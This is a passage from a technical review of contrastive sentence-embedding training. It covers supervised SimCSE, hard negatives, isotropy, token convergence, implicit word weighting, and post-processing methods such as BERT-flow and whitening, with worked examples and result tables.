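Using the contradictions as hard negatives raised the entailment model's score from 84.9 to 86.2. This difference between two single runs could be chance, but that is less likely because all three hard-negative weights gave nearly the same result. Pushing the neutral sentences away as well gave 85.3, perhaps because many of them are close enough to the premise to deserve a high rating. The score also fell from 86.2 to 85.0 with a further 52,000 pairs from ANLI, a more difficult NLI dataset, and to 84.2 with separate encoders for the two sentences.

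The final model averages 81.57, which is 5.3 points above unsupervised SimCSE. It gains 8.2 points on SICK-Relatedness and 7.4 on the STS Benchmark, but only 2.3 on each of the 2013 and 2016 tests. SICK's sentences come from captions of photographs and videos, and SNLI's premises are photograph captions too, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar sentences. But similar sentences alone aren't enough, since training on pairs of photograph captions gave a score of only 81.4 in the comparison above.

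Sentence-BERT, which uses NLI labels but no contrastive loss, scored slightly lower than unsupervised SimCSE, which uses the contrastive loss but no labels. Combining the two works much better than using either alone, although Sentence-BERT also differs in pooling and training settings. The labels matter less for classification, where average accuracy on the usual seven tasks is 85.81 percent for unsupervised SimCSE, 86.51 percent for supervised SimCSE and 87.41 percent for Sentence-BERT.

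### What the labels do to the geometry

Entailment pairs train the encoder to give similar outputs for different wordings, not just for the same sentence under different noise. This is closer to what alignment measures when the test pairs are paraphrases. Gao and colleagues report that the labels improved alignment over unsupervised SimCSE. The contradictions also train the encoder to separate sentences that share most of their words.

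Gao and colleagues illustrate the result with a search through 150,000 photograph captions. For the query "A dog runs on the green grass near a wooden fence", Sentence-BERT's closest match repeated almost the whole query but put the dog near a grove of trees. Supervised SimCSE's closest match was "The dog by the fence is running on the grass". The paper shows only a couple of such queries, too few to measure the difference between the models.

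It is harder to establish whether labels also spread the embeddings further. Gao and colleagues plotted alignment against uniformity for a range of BERT models, and in discussing the plot they credit the labels only with better alignment. *Narrowing the Gap between Supervised and Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (2023) cites the same plot as evidence that the supervised model is better on both measures, and attributes the model's higher STS score to both improvements together. A plot of finished models can't support that causal claim, because the labels also changed which sentences are neighbours.

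The loss gives little reason to expect a much wider spread of embeddings. Each premise has only one contradiction among several hundred thousand training sentences, so moving the two apart barely affects the average cosine. The contradictions of other premises in the batch double the number of ordinary negatives, but batch size made little difference to SimCSE. The positive pairs could even make the spread less uniform. "An animal is outdoors" follows from thousands of premises, and pulling them all towards similar sentences also pulls them towards one another.

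*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme version of this. The paper's method samples hard negatives without labels, and in a limiting case it gathers each class of inputs into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters as far apart as possible. If ten equally large classes each shrink to a single point, the embeddings use only 9 dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, that gives an IsoScore of 0.01 and a uniformity of −2.2, far from the −3.99 of an even spread. Sentences don't fall into fixed classes, so the result applies to them only loosely, but it shows that hard negatives can separate inputs very well without producing an isotropic space.

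### Word vectors in language models

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) directly compares unsupervised and supervised contrastive training. It uses the published models from LLM2Vec, which first enables bidirectional attention, so that each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and trains the model to fill in masked tokens. LLM2Vec then adds contrastive training, either unsupervised with dropout pairs or supervised. The paper examines Sheared-Llama (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) at each stage.

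To measure anisotropy, Feng and colleagues sampled the vectors of words in the Word-in-Context dataset 1,000 times and computed the average cosine at every layer. In Sheared-Llama, bidirectional attention raised the average at all layers. They report the reverse in one sentence of their conclusion, but both their introduction and results section report an increase. The model with supervised contrastive training had the highest average, and the one with unsupervised training had the lowest, with a decline in the later layers. They plot these averages without giving the values, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

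In Word-in-Context, a classifier has to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier whose only input is the cosine between the word's two vectors.

| Stage | Sheared-Llama 1.3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 53.6 |
| Bidirectional attention | 51.8 | 58.2 |
| Unsupervised contrastive training added | 62.9 | 60.0 |
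| Supervised contrastive training added | 65.0 | 61.8 |

On the 280 test pairs, supervised training got six more answers right than unsupervised training with the smaller model and five more with the larger, differences too small to rank the two methods. But supervised training's higher average cosine evidently did no great harm, even in a test that depends entirely on cosines. Only the order of the cosines matters, as with Spearman's correlation, because the classifier can put its threshold anywhere. The accuracies don't support Feng and colleagues' recommendation to use unsupervised training for tasks that compare vectors by similarity, which they make because it reduces anisotropy.

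Word-level results also don't carry over to sentences automatically. LLM2Vec averages the token vectors to get a sentence embedding, and the contrastive loss acts on that average. Think of each token vector as the sum of three parts at right angles to one another: an offset $m$ common to all text, a part $s$ shared by the tokens of one sentence, and a part $e$ specific to the token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the average cosines are roughly

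$$\text{words: }\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|s\|^2+\|e\|^2},\qquad \text{sentences: }\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|s\|^2+\|e\|^2/n}$$

Suppose the squared lengths of $m$, $s$ and $e$ are 1, 1 and 8 before training and 1, 2 and 2 afterwards. The average cosine between random words rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while the average cosine between 20-token sentences falls from 0.42 to 0.32. Supervised training could therefore both raise the anisotropy of word vectors and lower that of sentence embeddings, by making each token carry more of the sentence's content and less of its own.

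Another of their measurements fits this account. In the supervised model, words from the same sentence became more similar from layer to layer. In the example, their cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But a larger common offset would also raise this cosine, and only the average cosine between sentence embeddings could distinguish the two explanations. The supervised and unsupervised models were also trained on different text, so labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

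### How developers train embedding models now

Most developers of general embedding models in 2025 and 2026 start from a large language model, but their loss still closely resembles that of supervised SimCSE. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure at Google in *Gemini Embedding 2*. They start from Gemini's weights, let every token attend in both directions, average the token vectors and project the result to 3,072 dimensions. The first training stage uses large batches of noisy pairs, such as a query and a matching text. The second covers many specific tasks, and many of its examples include a hard negative. A mask removes other examples in the batch that have the same query or target, since these would be false negatives.

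Writing a contradiction by hand for every query is impractical at this scale, so developers usually mine hard negatives. An existing model ranks a large collection of texts by similarity to the query, and the developer picks highly ranked texts that aren't the labelled answer. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), which adapts the small language model Qwen2-0.5B, takes seven negatives from ranks 50 to 100. Skipping the higher ranks presumably avoids texts that answer the query but aren't labelled as answers. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) also uses seven hard negatives, with Qwen3 models. For classification and clustering, it drops the ordinary in-batch negatives because texts of the same class would be false negatives.

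Temperatures for the contrastive loss have stayed in the range that worked for BERT. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* uses 0.01, and *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses 0.05.

Developers disagree more about how much emphasis the hard negatives need. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) trained *EmbeddingGemma*, a Google model with 308 million parameters, by multiplying each hard negative's term by $e^{5c}$, where $c$ is its current cosine with the query. For a cosine of 0.8 the weight is about 55, far beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tried. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) dropped this weighting from the successor model, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, explaining that it amplified noisy positive pairs, especially early in training, and made the gradients of different tasks more unequal.

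Both EmbeddingGemma models are also trained with a loss term meant specifically to spread out the embeddings. It is the mean squared cosine between different queries in a batch, plus the same quantity for the target texts. Since a mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, a low value also forces the average cosine towards 0. This fits the developers' observation that they could leave out a separate term for the mean. The expansion of the contrastive loss's negative term shows that it already contains a similar penalty, which the extra term strengthens.

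*EmbeddingGemma 2* justifies the spreading term partly on practical grounds, arguing that evenly spread embeddings should survive rounding to fewer bits and suit the approximate search methods in vector databases. It also cites earlier work linking isotropy to better performance on tasks. The paper's own experiment started from a model trained to imitate a larger one and compared more imitation with a final stage of contrastive training. On a benchmark of image, video and document tasks, further imitation left the score at about 52.3, while the final stage raised it to 55.5. This comparison can't isolate the benefit of isotropy, because the final stage introduced the contrastive loss, the spreading term and new training data all at once.

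These technical reports more often present isotropy as an aim than as a measured result. For models that take a task prompt, a single figure would be incomplete, because isotropy varies with the prompt. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) does measure isotropy in a Turkish encoder before and after a training phase. The developers trained the encoder to reproduce the embeddings of a much larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and added the same kind of spreading term with a weight of 0.05.

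| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 118 | 157 |
| Share of variance in the largest direction | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Retrieval score (0 to 1) | 0.236 | 0.593 |

The offset shared by the embeddings almost vanished, while the number of dimensions in use grew by only a third. Retrieval improved greatly, but this phase used no contrastive loss, and the encoder was also learning from the larger model which texts belong together. Learning this from the larger model could by itself explain most of the improvement in retrieval.

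## What contrastive training does to the words inside a sentence

The contrastive loss depends only on sentence embeddings, but an encoder computes these from token vectors, so training changes the token vectors too. In particular, the token vectors within a sentence move closer together, and informative words gain influence on the sentence embedding relative to words such as "the" and "is". Either change could raise STS scores even if spreading out the sentence embeddings did not.

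### Tokens that converge

Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022), in *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, compared two sentence encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with the pretrained networks behind them. Both encoders average their token vectors, and their developers had trained them contrastively on over a billion pairs of texts. Xiao and colleagues ran 1,359 sentences from the STS Benchmark's test set through all four models and computed three measures at each layer:

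- the average cosine between random tokens from different sentences
- self-similarity, the average cosine between one word's vectors in different sentences
- within-sentence similarity, the average cosine between a sentence's token vectors and their mean

They subtracted the first measure from the other two, a correction Ethayarajh had introduced. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, even a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors differ more from one another than the vectors of unrelated words do.

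In both trained encoders, the average cosine between random tokens was close to 0 in the output layer. The word vectors of the supervised Llama models that Feng and colleagues examined had instead become more anisotropic, so the effect on tokens seems to depend on the model or the training data.

Within-sentence similarity rose sharply in the output layer, reaching 0.834 in the trained MPNet. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that tokens in the same sentence are 83.4 percent similar to one another, but that is an overstatement because they compared each token with the mean, not with the other tokens. Even ten tokens at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean, since each is part of it. A cosine of 0.834 with the mean corresponds to about 0.7 between two tokens, which is still very high for different words. Subtracting the model's average cosine also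 exaggerates the rise, because an untuned model with an average of 0.5 can't score above 0.5 after the subtraction.

Training also reduced the influence of a few coordinates (individual entries in the vectors). The table shows how much the largest ones contributed to self-similarity in the output layer.

| | MPNet, untuned | MPNet, trained | MiniLM, untuned | MiniLM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
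| Share of the top coordinate | 54.8% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of the top three | 74.1% | 1.4% | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Coordinates that supply half the total | 1 of 768 | 209 of 768 | 31 of 384 | 121 of 384 |

A coordinate with the same large value in every vector raises every cosine, so these figures partly measure the common offset again. To test whether the top coordinates also affect which tokens count as similar, Xiao and colleagues deleted them and compared the cosines among 1,000 tokens before and after. When they deleted the top coordinate of untuned MPNet, the new cosines explained only 39 percent of the variance in the originals. The figure was 99 percent for untuned MiniLM, so its top coordinate had little effect, and over 99 percent for both trained models.

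### Content words and function words

Average self-similarity changed much less, but individual words changed in opposite directions. Among the 400 most frequent tokens, Xiao and colleagues found that self-similarity in MPNet rose for words such as "piano", "onion" and "guitar" and fell for "has", "is" and "was". In MiniLM, it rose for "house" and "coffee" and fell for "the", "a" and several punctuation marks. The changes in the two models correlated at 0.857 across the 204 most frequent tokens and above 0.8 across all 400, so they aren't accidents of one training run.

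Xiao and colleagues use the term "spurious contextualization" for changes in a word's vector across contexts that are unrelated to the word's meaning. According to them, contrastive training reduces these changes for content words and increases them for function words. They suggest that content words determine a sentence's position in the embedding space, and that the vectors of function words shift accordingly.

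Self-similarity can't show whether a shift is spurious, though. We judge that by common sense about how much the meaning of "piano" or "has" should vary. The pattern may also follow from the convergence of tokens alone. If every token vector lies near its sentence's position, a word's self-similarity mostly reflects how similar its sentences are to one another. Sentences containing "guitar" tend to share a topic, unlike those containing "has". We would then see the same pattern whichever words determined a sentence's position.

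Pretraining already seems to make function words reflect a text's topic. According to *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), function words in the late layers of ModernBERT and BigBird, two pretrained encoders, indicate an abstract's specialty almost as well as its content words do. Contrastive training may therefore strengthen this existing tendency.

### Temperature, batch size and pooling

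To check that their findings didn't depend on particular settings, Xiao and colleagues trained MPNet themselves on 314,000 entailment pairs from NLI data, without hard negatives. They mostly used batches of 64 and made one pass through the data. With well-chosen settings, the embeddings spread out within the first 200 of about 4,900 steps and changed less afterwards.

Higher temperatures lowered the average cosine similarity between tokens, as the theory predicts. At a temperature of 0.1, tokens within a sentence also converged more than at 0.05, and the embedding of a given word varied more across sentences. Xiao and colleagues speculate that excessive convergence explains why high temperatures hurt performance, but they report no STS scores for these runs.

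Xiao and colleagues found that a very low temperature made token embeddings more anisotropic than they were in untuned MPNet. In the SimCSE experiments, a temperature of 0.001 lowered the STS Benchmark score by only 1.3 points. If that model's sentence embeddings also stayed anisotropic, it scored well without spreading them out. The comparison is only suggestive, because SimCSE used BERT and Xiao and colleagues measured token embeddings rather than sentence embeddings.

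Batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 gave similar results by the end of training, though the measures settled at different speeds. The pooling method mattered somewhat more. Averaging the token vectors produced the most isotropic tokens. With the first-token vector, the average cosine was still falling when training ended. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens made within-sentence similarity high enough that Xiao and colleagues call it unacceptable.

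Tokens converged with all three methods. This is unsurprising with averaging, because the mean mostly keeps what the tokens share. With first-token pooling, the loss doesn't depend directly on the final vectors of the other tokens, so they probably converged as a side effect of changes to the layers that all tokens pass through.

### Informative words count for more

Before BERT, people often built sentence embeddings by averaging fixed word vectors, and giving rare words more weight than common ones improved the results considerably. Contrastive encoders have no such explicit weights, but Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* that training gives them similar weights implicitly.

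They measure how informative a word $w$ is by its information gain:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_v P(v\mid w)\,\log\frac{P(v\mid w)}{P(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the frequency of word $v$ in the whole collection, and $P(v\mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. The gain is small for "the", because a sentence with "the" in it could be about anything. It is large for "guitar", which makes words such as "playing" and "music" much more likely.

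Their theoretical argument uses a simplified contrastive task. The encoder gives each word one fixed vector and averages these vectors, and the model has to say whether two sentences are the same or a random pair. Its probability that they are the same is a sigmoid of the dot product of the two sentence vectors, which is the average dot product over all pairs of words:

$$s\cdot s'=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{w\in s}\sum_{w'\in s'}w\cdot w'$$

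The logarithm of a sigmoid is concave, so its value at the average of several inputs is at least the average of its values at those inputs. The sentence-level objective is therefore never lower than a word-level one, which scores each pair of words separately. The word-level objective is that of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, with the whole sentence as the context. In trained word2vec models, half the squared length of a word's vector is approximately the word's information gain, so informative words have longer vectors and contribute more to the average of the word vectors.

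This result describes the optimum of a lower bound, which may differ from that of the real objective. Kurita and colleagues also note that they assume dot products instead of cosines and ignore the effect of context on word vectors, which is most of what BERT's layers produce. The theorem makes implicit weighting plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from real encoders.

They estimated each word's weight in two ways. Integrated gradients replaces the words with padding, moves gradually back to the real sentence and adds up how strongly the embedding responds to each word. SHAP hides different combinations of words and averages the effect of restoring each word. The table shows the percentage of variation in the weights that information gain explains (R²) for 3,000 sentences from the STS Benchmark.

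| Encoder | Gradients, untuned | Gradients, trained | SHAP, untuned | SHAP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised SimCSE, BERT | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised SimCSE, BERT | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE, RoBERTa | 2.0 | 29.7 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Supervised SimCSE, RoBERTa | 2.0 | 29.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 30.8 |

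With integrated gradients, training strengthens the relationship from almost none to moderate in most encoders. In the sentence "a man is playing guitar.", for example, training raised the weight of "guitar" and lowered those of "is" and the full stop. The results for Wikipedia, NLI and the 2012 STS test were similar.

Averaged BERT vectors already matched information gain fairly well before training. Sentence-BERT scores 20 points higher on the STS tests, but its match is slightly worse. However, the slope of the regression doubled, which means its word weights became more unequal, so stronger weighting could still explain part of the higher score.

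The relationship is weaker when measured with SHAP, with information gain explaining only 1.2 percent of the variation for unsupervised SimCSE on BERT. Kurita and colleagues rely on integrated gradients because other researchers have criticised SHAP as unreliable, but without a third method it is hard to know which estimate is more accurate.

The specific role of information gain is also uncertain. When word weights were measured with integrated gradients, rarity, defined as $-\log P(w)$, explained them better than information gain did for all nine trained encoders. For unsupervised SimCSE on BERT, rarity explained 37.9 percent and information gain 32.4 percent. The two quantities are correlated, so this hardly affects the claim that contrastive encoders emphasise informative words, but the measurements are not evidence for the theorem over a cruder explanation based on rarity.

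Content words already matter in untuned BERT. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) divides the similarity of two sentences into contributions from pairs of tokens. Noun-noun and noun-verb pairs contributed most even in BERT with first-token pooling, which had the lowest correlation with human ratings of the models compared. Contrastive training probably affects the size of content words' contribution more than it affects which words contribute.

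Implicit weighting and the convergence of tokens may be the same process. An encoder that averages its output vectors gives every token an equal share of the sentence embedding. To give a word like "guitar" more influence, the network can lengthen that word's vector or put information about it into the vectors of words like "a" and "is". The second method makes the tokens converge.

### How reweighting also spreads the embeddings

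Reweighting would lower the average cosine as well as improve the ranking. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the sentence embedding is their sum. "The dog is on the beach" and "The bank is on the corner" share "the", "is" and "on", and "the" appears twice in each, so their cosine is 6/8, or 0.75. "A dog plays at a beach" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence, but they share only "dog" and "beach", so their cosine is 2/8, or 0.25.

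If we now multiply the vectors of the function words by 0.2, the order reverses:

| Compared with "The dog is on the beach" | Equal weights | Function words at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank is on the corner" | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| "A dog plays at a beach" | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Nearly all random pairs in a large collection are unrelated, like the dog and the bank, so their average cosine would fall too. Reweighting would then improve both isotropy and STS scores.

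Large language models show the same connection between function words and the common offset. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) multiplied text embeddings by the model's output matrix to find the vocabulary items they most resembled. Embeddings from untuned models mostly resembled words such as "and" and "the". After the models were converted into embedding models, the embedding of a text about a video game's release resembled words such as "game" and "November". The biggest change was in the embeddings' average position along the first principal component, which amounts to a shift in the common offset. Adjusting this component alone brought out the key words. The exception was GritLM, which shifted slightly the other way, perhaps because its developers also trained it to predict the next token.

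This emphasis on key words may not require pushing texts apart. *Text2Token* (2025) trains a model to predict a text's key tokens, without a conventional contrastive loss, and reports changes in the embedding space similar to those from contrastive training.

### Separating the two explanations

One could test the explanations by changing one thing at a time in untuned BERT. Subtracting the mean embedding from every sentence embedding would bring the average cosine close to 0 without reweighting any words. Both estimates used by Kurita and colleagues would stay the same, because they depend only on how the embedding changes when the input does. To reweight the words alone, one could average the token vectors using weights measured in a contrastive encoder, then add a constant vector that restores the original average cosine. The STS scores of the two versions would show how much each change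 contributes. Testing the effect of evening out the variances would need a separate run.

The result isn't obvious in advance. In the example above, subtracting the part that the dog and bank sentences share would reduce their cosine to 0 and leave the related pair at 0.38, so spreading the embeddings apart would also correct the order on its own. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Kurita and colleagues ran this test.

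In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment, testing two corrections to fixed word vectors. Centring subtracts the mean, and whitening also makes the variance equal in all directions. They calculated the means and variances either by counting every word in the vocabulary equally or by weighting words by their frequency in text. The table gives scores on the STS Benchmark.

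| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Centring, words counted equally | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Centring, words counted by frequency | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| Whitening, words counted equally | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Whitening, words counted by frequency | 66.92 | 66.50 |

The frequency-weighted mean is roughly the average sentence embedding, so subtracting it removes the offset that sentences share. This subtraction raised scores by 6 points with GloVe and 2 with word2vec. Whitening can make the variance perfectly even across either the vocabulary or running text, but the scores of the two versions differ by 10 to 15 points, so an even spread over the vocabulary is not enough. Across the original and corrected word vectors, the ordinary average cosine correlated with STS scores at only 0.04, while a frequency-weighted measure of symmetry correlated at 0.83.

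This still doesn't separate the effect of spreading from that of reweighting, because frequency-weighted whitening does both. Yokoi and colleagues explain that it also gives informative, infrequent words longer vectors, and so more weight in the sentence.

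## Spreading embeddings without contrastive training

Post-processing transforms finished embeddings and leaves the encoder unchanged. It spreads the embeddings out without using positive pairs, which makes it the closest thing to a control for contrastive training. On BERT-base, it recovers about half of unsupervised SimCSE's gain on STS. Isotropy may not account for all of that half, because post-processing also changes how much each word contributes to the embedding.

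### Word frequency and BERT-flow

Li and colleagues, who developed the post-processing method BERT-flow, trace the trouble with BERT's embeddings to word frequency. BERT predicts a hidden word $x$ from its context $c$ by multiplying the context's vector $h_c$ with the word's vector $w_x$. In a well-trained language model, the result is approximately

$$h_c\cdot w_x\approx \mathrm{PMI}(x,c)+\log p(x)+\lambda_c$$

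PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is high when the word and the context occur together more often than chance would predict, so it reflects meaning. The middle term is the logarithm of the word's frequency, which does not depend on the context. The model must still account for it, because "the" is a likelier guess than "guitar" almost anywhere. The last term depends only on the context.

Li and colleagues found that word frequency shapes BERT's table of word vectors. The 100 most frequent words have vectors with an average length of 0.95, while words ranked beyond 5,000 average 1.45. The mean distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours also rises, from 0.77 to 1.30. They argue that the sparse regions around rare words contain "holes" where meaning is poorly defined, and that a sentence's average vector can land in one. But the distance to the neighbours is always between 0.81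 and 0.95 times the average length. Rare words may therefore be further apart mainly because their vectors are longer, and the holes are still a conjecture.

BERT-flow maps the sentence embeddings onto a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction. The map is a stack of simple steps that can each be undone exactly. One kind of step splits the vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$, keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with $b+g(a)$, where $g$ is a small neural network. Subtracting $g(a)$ reverses the step. Other steps shuffle the coordinates or shift and rescale them. Training adjusts the map to maximise

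$$\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}\right|$$

averaged over many sentences, where $u$ is BERT's embedding, $z$ is the transformed one and $p$ is the Gaussian density. The left-hand term alone would pull every sentence to the origin. The other term prevents this by rewarding maps that expand the space. Training requires only unlabelled sentences.

Li and colleagues stress that an invertible map loses no information, but invertibility doesn't determine which sentences end up close together. Many invertible maps turn the same embeddings into a Gaussian, and they can place quite different sentences side by side. A flow presumably helps only because it is too simple to rearrange BERT's neighbourhoods completely.

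BERT-flow's embeddings also don't seem to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite a finding that BERT-flow scores lower on the STS Benchmark than plain averaged BERT when similarity is measured by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. In a standard Gaussian with 768 dimensions, nearly all vectors have almost the same length, so both measures would rank sentence pairs almost identically.

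Simpler corrections achieve most of what the flow does. Li and colleagues compared several of them on the STS Benchmark, starting from the average of BERT's last-layer embeddings. Standardising subtracts the mean from each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation.

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.29 |
| Largest singular direction removed | 51.79 |
| Ten largest singular directions removed | 60.40 |
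| Standardised | 55.46 |
| Standardised, then six directions removed | 63.51 |
| BERT-flow | 65.62 |

The runs without standardising seem to leave the mean in the embeddings. If so, the largest singular direction is nearly the same as the common offset. Removing that direction added 4.5 points, and removing nine more added another 8.6. The offset therefore seems to lower scores less than the other nine directions combined, as we would expect if an offset mostly preserves the order of the cosines.

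### Whitening step by step

Su and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative in 2021, known as BERT-whitening. It needs only the mean $\mu$ of a set of embeddings and their covariance matrix. If the columns of $U$ are the principal axes and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them, the whitened embedding is

$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top(x-\mu)$$

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the embeddings onto their principal axes, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The variance is then 1 in every direction, which gives an IsoScore of 1 on the sentences used to fit the transformation.

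For example, the two-dimensional embeddings A = (25, 13), B = (23, 15), C = (17, 5) and D = (15, 7) have a mean of (20, 10). Subtracting it gives (5, 3), (3, 5), (−3, −5) and (−5, −3). These points lie mostly along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 5.66 along it and 1.41 across it. Rotating the points so that this diagonal becomes the first axis puts A at (5.66, 1.41). Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation then moves the four points to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square.

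| Cosine with A | Original | Mean subtracted | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0 |
| C | 0.981 | −0.88 | 0 |
| D | 0.999 | −1 | −1 |

In the original embeddings, A is closest to D, which lies on the opposite side of the mean. Subtracting the mean makes B much closer to A than C is, because A and B agree on the long axis. Whitening gives both axes equal influence, so C, which agrees with A only on the short axis, becomes as close to A as B is.

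Whether whitening improves the embeddings depends on what the axes encode. It corrects a bad ranking if the long axis reflects punctuation and the short one reflects the topic, but spoils a good ranking if the long axis reflects the topic. Whitening uses only the variances, which don't indicate which case applies.

### How much of the gain it recovers

Gao and colleagues evaluated flow and whitening on the seven STS tests, fitting both to unlabelled sentences from the NLI datasets. They pooled all the pairs in each test to get the scores in the table, except in the row for separate subsets. They reprinted the scores in that row from earlier papers, except the one for SimCSE.

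| Encoder | Untreated | Flow | Whitening | Unsupervised SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.70 | 66.55 | 66.28 | 76.25 |
| BERT-base, subsets scored separately | 63.69 | 65.38 | 67.63 | 76.46 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.57 | not tested | 61.73 | 76.57 |

With pooled scoring, flow and whitening each recover about half of SimCSE's gain on BERT-base, and whitening recovers about a quarter on RoBERTa-base. When the subsets are scored separately, flow recovers 13 percent of the gain on BERT-base and whitening recovers 31 percent. Fitting the transformations to the test sentences instead raises these shares to 46 percent for flow and 43 percent for whitening.

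The 13 percent may be too low. Li and colleagues reported a score of 58.56 on the STS Benchmark for the flow fitted to NLI sentences, but Gao and colleagues got 68.66 when they retrained it with the original code. With the higher score, the share would be about a quarter.

Pooling the subsets of a test favours post-processing. On the 2012 test, whitening raised the pooled score from 39.70 to 57.83, but it raised the score with separate subsets only from 57.86 to 61.69. Untreated BERT probably gives all the pairs in some subsets higher cosines than the pairs in others, whatever their meaning, and whitening makes the subsets more comparable. This helps a search engine with a mixed collection, but the pooled gain is weaker evidence of how well the embeddings rank sentences of one kind.

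Post-processing adds less to a model that has already learned from labels. Whitening raised Sentence-BERT's score from 74.89 to 77.00, and flow raised it to 76.60. Supervised SimCSE, trained on the same kind of data, scored 81.57. Whitening added 2.4 points to a RoBERTa model trained in the same way as Sentence-BERT.

If evenness itself helped, whitening should work best when researchers fit it to the test sentences, because their variance is then almost perfectly even. Gao and colleagues also tried fitting it this way. The table shows the two tests that have no subsets, where pooling can't affect the result.

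| Encoder and test | Untreated | Whitening fitted to NLI | Whitening fitted to the test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, STS Benchmark | 53.87 | 68.24 | 71.34 |
| BERT, SICK-Relatedness | 62.06 | 63.73 | 60.40 |
| Sentence-BERT, STS Benchmark | 77.03 | 79.52 | 80.50 |
| Sentence-BERT, SICK-Relatedness | 72.91 | 76.91 | 72.54 |

The closer fit helped on the STS Benchmark, but on SICK it pushed both encoders slightly below their untreated scores, and flow did the same to BERT. SICK's sentences come from a narrow range of captions, so the directions in which they differ most may well carry their meaning, and flattening those directions would then do harm. NLI sentences vary in other ways, so a transformation fitted to them might preserve more of SICK's structure.

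Other attempts to enforce isotropy have also had mixed results. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's review cites one group that found isotropy calibration was negatively related to performance on downstream tasks. It cites another that called whitening a trick that helps only with similarity tasks, partly by overfitting.

### Why alignment gets worse

Gao and colleagues found that BERT models with both better alignment and better uniformity generally had higher STS scores. Flow and whitening greatly improved BERT's uniformity but worsened its alignment, whereas unsupervised SimCSE maintained good alignment.

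Removing a common offset from the embeddings is enough to make alignment worse. Worse alignment after post-processing therefore doesn't show that post-processing damages the embeddings of paraphrases, or that such damage is why it falls short of SimCSE. Suppose random sentences have a cosine of 0.8, all of it due to an offset at right angles to everything else, and paraphrases have a cosine of 0.9. The table shows the effect of subtracting the offset and scaling the vectors back to length 1.

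| | Cosine of paraphrases | Cosine of random pairs | Alignment | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the offset | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Without the offset | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

Alignment is now five times as high, which is considered much worse, but the ranking of the pairs has not changed. The squared distance between paraphrases is still half that between random sentences.

The worse alignment of whitened embeddings doesn't by itself show that whitening harmed them. SimCSE's position on the plot is more informative. During its training, random sentences moved apart while paraphrases stayed about as close as before, so the ratio of the two distances improved. Subtracting an offset can't achieve that. Whitening can change the ratio by rescaling directions, but it doesn't use paraphrase pairs, so any improvement depends on which directions happen to have the most variance. In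 Gao and colleagues' plots for the STS Benchmark, the cosines of similar sentences were more widely scattered under whitening than under SimCSE.

### Whitening also reweights words

A clean control would change only isotropy. Whitening fails this condition for sentence embeddings much as it does for fixed word vectors, because the directions it shrinks often encode word frequency. For example, an encoder could give every word its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and embed a sentence by adding up its words. If "the" appears in half of all sentences and "guitar" in one out of 1,000, the standard deviations along their directions are 0.5 and 0.032. Whitening can't even out the variance here without also giving rare words more weight. It divides by the standard deviations, so "guitar" ends up with about 16 times as much weight as "the".

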